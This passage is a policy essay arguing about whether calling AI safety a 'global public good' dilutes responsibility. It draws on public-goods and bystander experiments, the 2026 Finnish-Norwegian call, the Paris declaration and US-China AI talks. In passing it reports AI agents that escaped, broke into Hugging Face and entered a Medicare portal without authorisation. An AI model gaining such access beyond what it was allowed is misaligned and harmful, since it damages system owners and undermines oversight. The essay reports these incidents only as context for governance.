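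In 1988 Mark Isaac and James Walker compared giving in groups of 4 and 10 over ten rounds. When each token given returned 0.30 of its value to every member, the groups of four gave about a fifth of their tokens and the groups of ten gave about a third. When it returned 0.75, groups of both sizes gave a little under 60 per cent. Giving depended heavily on how much participants got back themselves, and the larger groups gave at least as much as the smaller ones.

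Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams extended the work to groups of 40 and 100 in 1994. At a return of 0.30, these groups gave more than the small ones. One possible reason is that a person who gives up a token loses 0.70 whatever the group's size, but in a group of 100 the token produces 30 in total. When the researchers cut the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, giving fell. They could afford such large groups because they rewarded many of the students with extra course credit instead of cash, and students may be more or less generous with credit than with money.

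Group size alone therefore didn't lower giving in these experiments, but it can do so indirectly when a fixed benefit is split among more people. If a token produces 3 in total, each member gets 0.75 in a group of four and 0.30 in a group of ten. Isaac and Walker's participants gave much less at the lower return. A public good isn't split in this way. The United States gains as much from a low risk of losing control of AI whether or not Peru gains too, so calling the good global doesn't reduce that gain.

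### Local and global funds

Other researchers let people choose between a fund for their own small group and a fund for several groups. Calvin Blackwell and Michael McKee found in 2003 that participants tended to favour the local fund when the two offered similar returns. When the wider fund paid better, they gave more to it but did not abandon the local one. In a 2014 study by Gerlinde Fellner and Gabriele Lünser, however, participants first tried to cooperate through the wider fund when it was better for everyone together, but over repeated rounds they cooperated less in that fund and more in the local one.

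In a study published in 2009, Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a game of this kind with more than a thousand adults in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each player could keep tokens, put them into a local fund shared by 4 people, or put them into a world fund shared by 12, including people in other countries. The researchers doubled the money in the local fund and tripled the money in the world fund, then divided each fund equally among the people who shared it.

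| Where a token goes | What its owner gets back | What everyone gets in total |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 1 |
| Local fund | 0.50 | 2 |
| World fund | 0.25 | 3 |

The world fund did the most good and cost the giver the most. People in more globalised countries gave more to it relative to the local fund, as did individuals with more international connections. This correlation doesn't prove that globalisation makes people more generous, but it suggests that willingness to contribute to a worldwide good varies, and that a large group doesn't always discourage contributions.

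These experiments give some support to starting at the national or regional level, because cooperation in a small group may last longer. They give much less support to the idea that a global label reduces total effort. In Buchan's game, the local funds also had a built-in advantage because they returned twice as much to the giver.

Students in a laboratory represent states poorly. A student decides alone and usually anonymously, with a few dollars at stake. A government has to persuade its legislature, can negotiate with other governments before it commits itself, and will have to deal with them for decades. Letting participants talk to one another usually raises giving in the laboratory, so results from the standard game may understate how much states would contribute. But students don't face military rivals or companies that threaten to move abroad, so the results could also overstate it.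 Buchan's sample was of adults rather than students, but it still used individuals to represent governments.

All players in the basic games also had the same number of tokens and the same choices, but the dilution argument concerns a group in which one or two members create most of the danger. Experiments with equal players can't show whether those members would feel less responsible once everyone else was included.

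### When one helper is enough

Studies of bystanders fit the argument better. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. The students then heard a recording that they believed was another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent among those who thought four others were.

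In a public-goods game every extra token helps, but in this experiment one person's call for help was enough, so each student could hope that another would make it. Help for the victim was therefore a best-shot good. Some AI safety work is similar. If ten governments notice the same dangerous fault in a model and any one of them could warn the developer, each may assume that another already has.

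Getting someone to accept a particular task can make them much more likely to act, even when others could act instead. In a study that Thomas Moriarty published in 1975, one researcher left a radio on a beach blanket and another pretended to steal it. When the first researcher had asked a neighbour to watch his things, 19 of 20 neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 4 of 20 when he had only made small talk. The beach was equally crowded in both cases.

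The samples were small, and a request from a stranger on a beach is much easier to accept than an expensive safety rule. Even so, the two studies together suggest that failing to name anyone weakens responsibility more than a large number of beneficiaries does.

### Companies that have to share their research

Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies would invest less in safety research if others expected them to share it, because competitors would get for free the results a company had paid for. The paper gives no figures for how much investment would fall.

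| | Keeps the method | Has to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the research | −10 | −10 |
| Savings from having fewer accidents | 8 | 8 |
| Profit from customers who leave less safe competitors | 6 | 0 |
| **Net gain to the company** | **4** | **−2** |

The company does the research only if it can keep the method to itself. Suppose the method, if shared, would be worth 8 to the company and 30 to everyone else. A demand to share it, meant to spread the benefit, would then prevent a project that costs 10 and is worth 38.

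How much sharing weakens a company's incentive to do safety research depends on where the company's own benefit comes from. If fewer accidents saved it 12 instead of 8, the research would be worth funding even without extra customers. If customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, as Askell and colleagues argued, companies win few of them through safety research and so lose little by sharing it. The worry that sharing discourages research is stronger for methods that sell well, such as one that makes a model noticeably more reliable in an office.

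Governments can also remove the disincentive. In the example, a grant of 3 would leave the company 1 better off for doing the research and sharing it, and the public would get something worth 30. A buyer with the same aim could pay for the method once it works. Blomquist and colleagues call for incentives that sustain private investment while spreading the benefit, but they don't specify how to design them.

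The good that everyone shares is the low risk, so calling safety a public good doesn't commit a company to publishing everything it learns. A government could require every developer to meet the same safety standard and let the inventor of a good method sell it to the rest. This would preserve the reward for research, though a high price could delay smaller developers in adopting the method.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

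Recent diplomacy offers a test of whether treating safety as a global concern makes it everybody's duty. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a short statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones. The statement doesn't use the phrase "global public good", but its signatories treat control of these models as a concern for industry, governments and society everywhere. They then divide the work:

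| Who | What the leaders want them to do |
|---|---|
| Companies | Develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks |
| Governments and regional organisations | Coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
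| UN members | Build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds |

An AI company can't reasonably claim that testing its models is humanity's job, because the leaders assigned that job to companies. This is strong evidence that responsibility for a global concern can be divided.

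However, the division puts Iceland and the United States in the same category, "governments", although only the United States has leading developers to regulate. The leaders also put mandatory testing on the companies' list, but only a government can make a test mandatory for a company's competitors, and the call doesn't specify which governments should.

The call is also legally weak. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it isn't binding, creates no UN agency and doesn't specify the capability thresholds that would bring states together. Governments would have to negotiate these points later.

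At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, including two Finns and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Most were heads of state or government, but Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. A day later the total was 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The number of endorsements since then is unclear. Leaders from 31 countries had attended an online meeting by late October, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, but a leader can attend without endorsing the text. Experts from interested countries are due to discuss possible international mechanisms.

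Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, and the US president rejects global control of AI. reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mainly use AI and don't host the leading companies. So the governments with the most power over developers accepted none of the tasks.

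This is a serious limit on the call, but it doesn't dilute the leading developers' responsibility. The signatories weren't responsible for the leading American and Chinese models before they signed, so they had little of that responsibility to share. They mainly added to the number of governments demanding that somebody else act, which leaves the developers with more governments to answer to and just as much work to do.

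### The Paris declaration

Some of the call's supporters took the idea further in Paris on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments and companies cite the call, describe the protection of citizens, businesses and institutions as a "collective responsibility", and say no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The dilution argument is an objection to this kind of language.

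But the signatories then adopt the principle that each party is responsible and accountable according to its role, and the developers make the most specific promises. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A shutdown mechanism could be used on an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, provided the company noticed the problem in time.

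Other parts are more tentative. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The parties will only explore whether a new system for sharing warnings would help.

The parties also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which could help people compare models. It could also give a company a reason to run fewer tests, if it fears that a bad result will look worse than no result. A compulsory minimum set of tests would remedy this, but the declaration can't impose one.

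Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. Government.nl names nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The Government.nl list includes France, Britain and Japan, none of which had signed the September call at its launch. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris.

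Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French safety group with which one of the 2025 paper's sixteen authors is affiliated, said the declaration lacks means of enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions either. In Paris, then, the parties stated the developers' duties quite clearly but did little to enforce them, which solves only half of the problem in the dilution argument.

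### Could governments act today?

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that the September call wastes time. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He says a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on as before. He wants the European Union and the American government to enforce existing EU law and hacking laws now, and to make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct.

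Spielkamp is right that developers can secure their tests without waiting for a treaty, and that some governments already have relevant powers. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn against wasting time on international agreements for safety measures that individual organisations can carry out themselves.

Existing law may not go as far as he hopes. The EU's maximum rate for fining model providers is 3 per cent of turnover, so a fine of 1 billion euros would require a turnover of at least 33 billion. The main American hacking law applies to people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but a prosecutor would have to connect the intrusion to a person with the necessary intent, which is harder than proving that the company was careless.

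His objection also depends on governments treating global talks as a substitute for enforcement. At least two signatories of the call have not. Von der Leyen signed it in September, and in October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also signed, and in November he promised binding national rules. These cases show that a government can support a global institution and press particular companies at the same time. But both governments had recent incidents to spur them on, and two cases can't show that this will continue.

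### Who is in charge?

When the UN Security Council met in September to discuss the dangers of AI, many members warned that the Council's work shouldn't interfere with that of other UN agencies. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior OECD official, responded in IPS Journal with the adage that "when everyone is in charge, no one is". She also objected that the heads of AI companies addressed the meeting, while nobody from civil society did and the Global South was heard only through member states' representatives.

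Her adage closely resembles the dilution argument, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks the Security Council should have considered the Finnish-Norwegian proposal, and she wants its supporters to go further, with mandatory risk registers and an emergency mechanism. The problem, in her view, is that many international bodies each cover part of the subject and none has the power to deal with all of it. They still wouldn't have that power if people stopped calling AI safety a global good.

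Ramos points out that governments have set up specialised bodies quickly, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s. She also takes a rule from the OECD's convention against bribery. Experts assess each member's performance, and the others can adopt the assessment even if one member objects, so a country can't block criticism of itself. In a body for AI safety, this rule would let other members publish a finding that a government had failed to inspect one of its developers. The rule wouldn't help against a government that refused to join.

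She sees a similar gap within countries. Only a few have an AI ministry, and she says those can't investigate or punish companies. A government that insisted on a purely national approach could therefore still have nobody in charge.

### Unequal shares

All countries can share a duty without each bearing an equal part of it. Every UN member has to contribute to the organization's regular budget, for example, but the United States owes 22 per cent of the total while the poorest members owe 0.001 per cent each. The smallest contributors' obligation does not excuse the United States from its own. Climate negotiators also combined a shared duty with unequal burdens, through the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

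Exact shares make failure to pay easier to see. If a UN member owes 100 million and pays 60 million, everyone knows it is 40 million short. The UN can say who owes money even though its sanction is mild. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes two years' contributions, and the United States has often paid late.

AI safety is harder to divide into percentages, but the tasks can still be specific. If host states had to inspect their developers and every state had to name a contact office, a host state that didn't inspect couldn't use another country's failure to name an office as an excuse. The September call comes closest to this, with separate lists for companies and governments. It would come closer if the government list distinguished states that host leading developers from those that don't.

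### Harm to people abroad

The dilution argument also rests on the assumption that narrower responsibility is stronger. That is reasonable when the people harmed can vote out the government that failed to prevent the harm. When they live in another country, a purely national view of responsibility can leave no one accountable to them.

In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. India sued the parent company in New York, but in 1986 the court sent the case to India, which it considered a more suitable place to hear it. In 1989 Union Carbide settled for 470 million dollars, although India had claimed more than 3 billion. The company's chief executive at the time of the leak never stood trial in India.

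India at least had authority over the plant, because it stood on Indian soil. A country harmed by a foreign AI model might have no power over the laboratory, the computers or the executives. If it also lacked the commercial leverage that Australia had over OpenAI after the Medicare breach, a shared international duty might be its only basis for demanding an explanation.

Governments have never been equally able to put pressure on the leading AI developers. American legislators and European regulators can already do it, but a government in a small, poor country often can't. That government may gain more from having AI safety recognised as a common interest than it loses if the global label weakens pressure on the developers.

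### When the argument holds

The term "global public good" describes who benefits from safety. The weakest step in the dilution argument is to infer from this that safety is everyone's duty. A town council is still responsible for its street lights even though every passer-by benefits from them, and the leaders who signed the September call gave companies and governments separate tasks. It is partly true that people feel a shared duty less strongly, but the experiments suggest that this depends more on what each party gains and whether anyone has accepted a particular task than on the size of the group.

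The argument does hold in some cases, such as when a declaration sets out a common duty without assigning it to anyone, especially if any one party could do the task. If ten governments all promise to "ensure safety", each can leave it to the others to issue a warning, and none will clearly have broken its promise.

Calling AI safety a global good also lets the leading developers off when governments postpone rules they could enforce now because they expect a treaty later. This would happen if the European Commission dropped its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on the grounds that a world body would eventually deal with escaped agents, or if Congress used the prospect of international standards as a reason not to require secure tests at home.

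The question is harder to judge when developers themselves appeal to shared responsibility. Sam Altman told the UN in September that laboratories in San Francisco shouldn't make the most important decisions about AI alone and that accountable governments should help shape them, according to reporter.gr. That is a fair argument about who should have authority. It would become an excuse if OpenAI treated a lack of government rules as permission to run insecure tests, because the company can secure its own computers without waiting for anyone.

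## Rivalry, sovereignty and unequal power

A company takes little risk by securing its own computers, but if a government orders all its country's AI developers to slow down, those in a rival country may overtake them. Even if rival countries trusted each other, many governments would resist outside control of companies on their territory, and most countries would still have little say in how anyone builds AI.

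### Why two states may both neglect safety

Blomquist and colleagues describe competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state hesitates to spend heavily on safety because it fears its competitors will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. In the table below, two states can each be careful or race, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B races |
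|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

As with Bob and Sally's radio station, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, when each could have had 3 if neither had raced.

These figures leave out the harm a country may do to itself by racing. An accident with advanced AI could hurt the country that caused it as badly as it hurts a rival. If both governments take this into account, they will value mutual care more, say at 4, and a lone lead less, say at 3.

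| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does best by being careful if B is careful, and by racing if B races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Once both states are careful, neither gains by changing course, but the same is true once both are racing. The outcome depends on trust. If p is the probability that B will be careful, A can expect

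4p from being careful, and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from racing

A does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is more than 50 per cent. At 70 per cent, A's expected payoff is 2.8 from being careful and 2.4 from racing. At 30 per cent, it is 1.2 from being careful and 1.6 from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it were certain that B would be careful.

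A government's responsibilities depend on which of the two games it is in. In an assurance game, each state's main duty is to show that it is being careful, for example by letting outsiders check its tests. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to reward care or punish racing.

### Which game is AI?

Whether a state gains from racing to lead in AI depends on how its government weighs the benefit of leading against the harm of a disaster. Suppose a lead is worth 10 to a state, and racing adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster. If the state would lose 100 in a disaster, racing adds an expected loss of 5 and is worthwhile. If it would lose 300, the added expected loss is 15 and racing isn't worthwhile. Two governments could therefore agree on the chance of a disaster but have different incentives to race because they disagree about how bad it would be.

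Cooperation fails even if only one government values the lead more. If A has the payoffs in the first table and B has those in the second, A will race, and B's best response is to race too.

The assurance game fits dangers that a state in the race can't escape, such as loss of human control or an accidental war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreeing that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained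 how anyone would monitor this. Nor has either explained which operations count as major. A promise without monitoring is more likely to hold in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that trusts its rival to keep the promise has no reason to break it.

Competition for commercial and military advantage looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. Bessent said on the same occasion that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A race is especially tempting when both sides think they can win, and Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

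Even a prisoner's dilemma can end in cooperation if the players meet repeatedly. If each round of the first game has a 50% chance of leading to another, there will be two rounds on average. Two states that both stay careful can then expect 3 + 3 = 6 each. A state that races in the first round gets 4, but its rival races from then on, so the first state can expect only 1 more, for a total of 5. Each state therefore does better by staying careful.

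Mutual restraint between rival states works only if each can tell that the other has begun to race and still has time to respond. Neither condition is certain for AI. A company can train a model in secret, and a government may believe that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will stay ahead permanently, leaving its rival unable to retaliate later.

Blomquist and colleagues note that presenting AI safety as a matter of national security may attract money and attention, but may also narrow the range of risks that governments consider and make international cooperation harder. A government that sees safety as protection from a rival will be reluctant to share safety research with that rival, especially when the same research makes AI more capable.

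### When nobody knows where the danger begins

"Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty", a 2012 paper by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, describes an experiment on a related problem. Participants in groups of ten could contribute to a common effort, and every member would lose a large sum if the group's total fell short of a danger threshold. They could make non-binding pledges before contributing.

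When participants knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups cooperated well enough to avoid the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, cooperation collapsed.

A simplified example shows why. Ten countries will each lose 30 if their combined contributions fall below a threshold, and each unit contributed costs 1. If the threshold is known to be 150 and nine countries contribute 15 each, the tenth can avoid losing 30 by contributing 15. Each country's contribution is therefore decisive, as in an assurance game.

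If the threshold is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra unit within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. On average, that unit saves the ten countries 3 in total, three times what it costs, but saves the country that pays for it only 0.30. That country will keep its money, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

The incentive to pay depends on the width of the range. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each unit paid within that range lowers the chance of the loss by ten percentage points and saves the payer 3 on average, so paying is worthwhile again. In this example, paying stops being worthwhile when the range is wider than 30 units. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a follow-up experiment published in 2014.

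Many proposals for AI, including the Finnish-Norwegian call, would have governments act when models cross capability thresholds. Lawmakers can set a precise threshold, like the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, but that doesn't establish where the danger begins. If governments believe the danger may lie well beyond the threshold, each will be tempted to let its developers go a little further. The experiment suggests that governments might readily sign an agreement based on such a threshold and then fail to keep it.

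It also suggests that research would help most by giving governments a similar idea of which capabilities make a disaster possible, even if they disagree about how many people it would kill. They currently lack a common standard, since nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* in The Korea Times. The article is by Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and AI laboratories together. He wants governments to start with shared definitions, and cites the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no binding limits. Within two months scientists had reported a hole in the layer, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.

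The comparison is imperfect because Barrett and Dannenberg's participants were equals whose contributions were added together, whereas a single AI developer might cross a dangerous threshold even if everyone else held back. Better measurement would then let governments identify that developer, but wouldn't give them the power to restrain it.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States rejects international control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", short for superintelligence, his preferred term for AI (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people must manage its "bad elements" very carefully.

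The exact wording is disputed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on reports from journalists travelling with the president, has "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation". The difference matters because only an objection to "globalist" regulation is compatible with strict American rules.

The American government cooperates with other countries on AI when the aim is to protect its technology. On 15 November it signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and secure supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Secure access to chips is a club good because members can exclude outsiders.

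China's foreign ministry objected to that arrangement the next day. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI was the common wealth of all humanity, and that countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). In September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had called for the United Nations to play the central role in a fair system of global governance (Xinhua's Japanese service, 2026).

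These statements sound more favourable to global rules than Trump's, but they mostly concern access to AI. China can't freely buy the best American chips, so it would gain from a principle against exclusive circles. Neither spokesperson offered to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese developers. A commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argues that all humanity shares the risks and that no country can resolve them alone. It also accuses some American companies of using talk of danger to keep competitors out.

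In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a global body called the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based provisionally in Shanghai. *Global Times* links its establishment to the 2026 World AI Conference and calls it the first intergovernmental organisation to deal with both the opportunities and challenges of AI. Such a body could help poorer members obtain AI and train officials. It would need American cooperation to protect anyone from an unsafe American model, but the United States is unlikely to give a Chinese-led organisation access to its laboratories. American-led bodies would face the same difficulty in China.

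### What the two governments are discussing

China and the United States still talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced a formal agreement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September | Officials hold a first discussion of AI during trade consultations |
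| 23–25 September | During Xi's visit, the two sides agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 10 November | Bessent says he expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 27 November | Planned date for the next round of talks |

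Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng lead the talks, and the Taiwanese news site udn (2026) reported that officials were preparing the November round as part of their trade consultations. It is unclear whether that round took place. Regular trade talks give the two sides many chances to discuss safety, but they also make it easier for either government to suspend the safety talks during a dispute over tariffs or chips.

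Bessent has mentioned serious dangers on the agenda, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In his speech of 10 November, he said that the incident channel should let each side warn the other promptly, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The two governments had yet to settle the channel's details when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

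Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other. A hotline between presidents is of little use if the American president doesn't know what has happened in a laboratory in San Francisco. The international channel therefore depends on national rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, which US federal law does not yet do.

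Experts disagree about which incidents should require a warning. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan, of the American think tank Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give both sides practice in using the channel, but would also require each to admit more failures to a rival.

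Gilad Abiri (2026), a legal scholar writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, wants the two governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on such duties would be more ambitious than a warning system, which only helps once something has gone wrong. It would also be compatible with sovereignty if each government enforced them on its own companies.

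### Why neither signed the Finnish-Norwegian call

The American and Chinese positions may partly explain why neither government was among the first to sign the Finnish-Norwegian call in September. The call proposes that UN members work towards an international institution, which Norwegian prime minister Støre compared to the IAEA (Anews). This proposal is close to what Trump rejects.

China's absence is harder to explain, because China wants the UN to have a central role. But the call also asks companies to give independent evaluators access to their models, and China may not want outsiders examining technology it considers vital to its security. China also has its own organisation to promote. The call would place most of the work on domestic companies in both countries, while many of the governments that signed would have little to change at home.

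Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA inspect their civil nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers accept such inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency that followed this model would have the most power over countries with no leading developers and the least over the United States and China.

Sovereignty gives a host government the sole right to inspect the laboratories on its territory, which makes its own responsibility greater. A government can reasonably argue that it will supervise its companies better than a world body would, but this argument is much weaker if the government relies on those companies' voluntary promises.

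### Most of the world has little computing power

Governments without leading developers have little influence over the risks they face. Miailhe estimates how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, China and the European Union. The last column of the table adds rounded shares of the world's population.

| Place | Share of AI computing power | Share of the world's people |
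|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 4% |
| China | 15% | 17% |
| European Union | 5% | 6% |
| Everywhere else | 5% | 73% |

On these figures, the United States has more than 200 times as much AI computing power per person as the countries in the last row. Miailhe gives no source for his estimate, but it matches a 2025 calculation by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's data covered only a minority of the world's large AI computing clusters, so the exact shares are uncertain.

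Even the 5 per cent in the last row overstates what those countries control, because foreign companies own some of the data centres there. Rivalry between the two largest powers can also limit what other countries may buy. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, but a Brazilian university that wants the same chips to test AI safety may also have to get the American government's permission.

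### Will safety rules slow development?

Blomquist and colleagues say developing countries have legitimate concerns that safety requirements will limit or delay their access to AI. They compare these concerns to the fears that led to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in climate talks.

Part of the worry is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. A test that costs 2 million is a minor expense for a company with 1 billion in revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a Kenyan firm that earns 4 million. Lawmakers can mostly avoid this by applying the strictest duties only to the largest models, as California does. Very few companies in developing countries train models that large.

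Delay is a harder problem, because people with few alternatives lose the most from waiting. Suppose an AI system misses 10 of every 100 tuberculosis cases. A hospital whose doctors miss only 5 should reject it. A district with no doctors, where 60 go unnoticed, would be much better off with it. A single global standard based on the hospital's needs would leave the district worse off. The district should have its own standard for this risk, as Oates's decentralization theorem implies.

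The same reasoning doesn't justify laxer rules on loss of control, since everyone shares that danger. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually benefit all economies so much that the distribution of costs hardly matters. Blomquist and colleagues answer that developing countries can't rely on a promise of future abundance. Without early representation, they could miss the near-term benefits and have no part in long-term decisions.

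### Criticism of the phrase "global public good"

Some critics object to the phrase itself. Scholars of colonialism's legacy have argued that apparently neutral climate agreements can be tools of economic and cultural control. Blomquist and colleagues report two versions of this criticism. One is that talk of a common good can be used to justify equal duties for countries that contributed unequally to the problem. The other is that the most powerful governments write the rules and then call them global.

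The second version seems more relevant to AI at present. No treaty imposes equal safety duties on poor countries, and the strongest resistance to binding rules comes from the country with the most developers. But a few governments and companies decide how much risk the rest of the world runs. Blomquist and colleagues cite Radoslav Dimitrov's 2016 account of the Paris climate talks, in which powerful states weakened binding commitments that mattered most to smaller and more vulnerable states. Powerful states could do the same in a global negotiation on AI.

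Public-goods theory partly supports the critics. Since nobody can opt out of a public good, people in Peru live with whatever risk American and Chinese developers create. That is a reason to give Peru a voice in the decision, even if it contributes little money.

In a 2021 article on COVID-19 vaccines, Nivedita Saksena criticised the idea of public goods. As Blomquist and colleagues summarise her argument, the idea directs attention to market failures, where private companies have too little incentive to act. The state's role then becomes to help markets instead of providing goods itself, and people overlook the injustice of deeper inequalities and barriers to access.

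A calculation shows how this could happen with AI. A test for dangerous medical advice costs 10 million per language. It would prevent the same injuries among a million speakers of one language in a rich country as among a million speakers of another in a poor country. The speakers in the rich country would pay 50 each for this protection, while those in the poor country, who have far less money, would pay 2 each.

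| Language | What its speakers would pay | Cost of the test | Result of the standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken in a rich country | 50 million | 10 million | Worth doing |
| Spoken in a poor country | 2 million | 10 million | Not worth doing |

Economists value a street light or a radio station by adding up what people would pay for it. Valuing safety this way makes the safety of the poor count for less, because they can afford less. Saksena's criticism is right about this method. A government could avoid the problem by treating a minimum level of safety as a right, or by giving equal weight to equal injuries.

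The criticism that public goods theory reduces the state to helping markets is less convincing, because the theory identifies work that private companies will neglect but leaves open whether the state should do it. Mill used the lighthouse to argue for public funding, and a government can run its own testing laboratory on the same grounds. The theory also doesn't define a fair distribution, so people who call AI safety a global public good still need a separate argument about justice.

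### Shared tests and a voice in the rules

Unequal power makes it unreasonable to expect the same work from every country, but smaller countries can still work together. If a laboratory that can test advanced models costs 60 million a year, few poor governments will build one, but twelve governments could share one for 5 million each. They would still need access to the models and an agreement on which languages and dangers to test first.

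Miailhe argues that countries should pool public research institutions, computing budgets and experts, an approach sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. He expects this to give them more influence over how others verify safety claims. A government needs its own test results to challenge a company's claims instead of taking its word for them.

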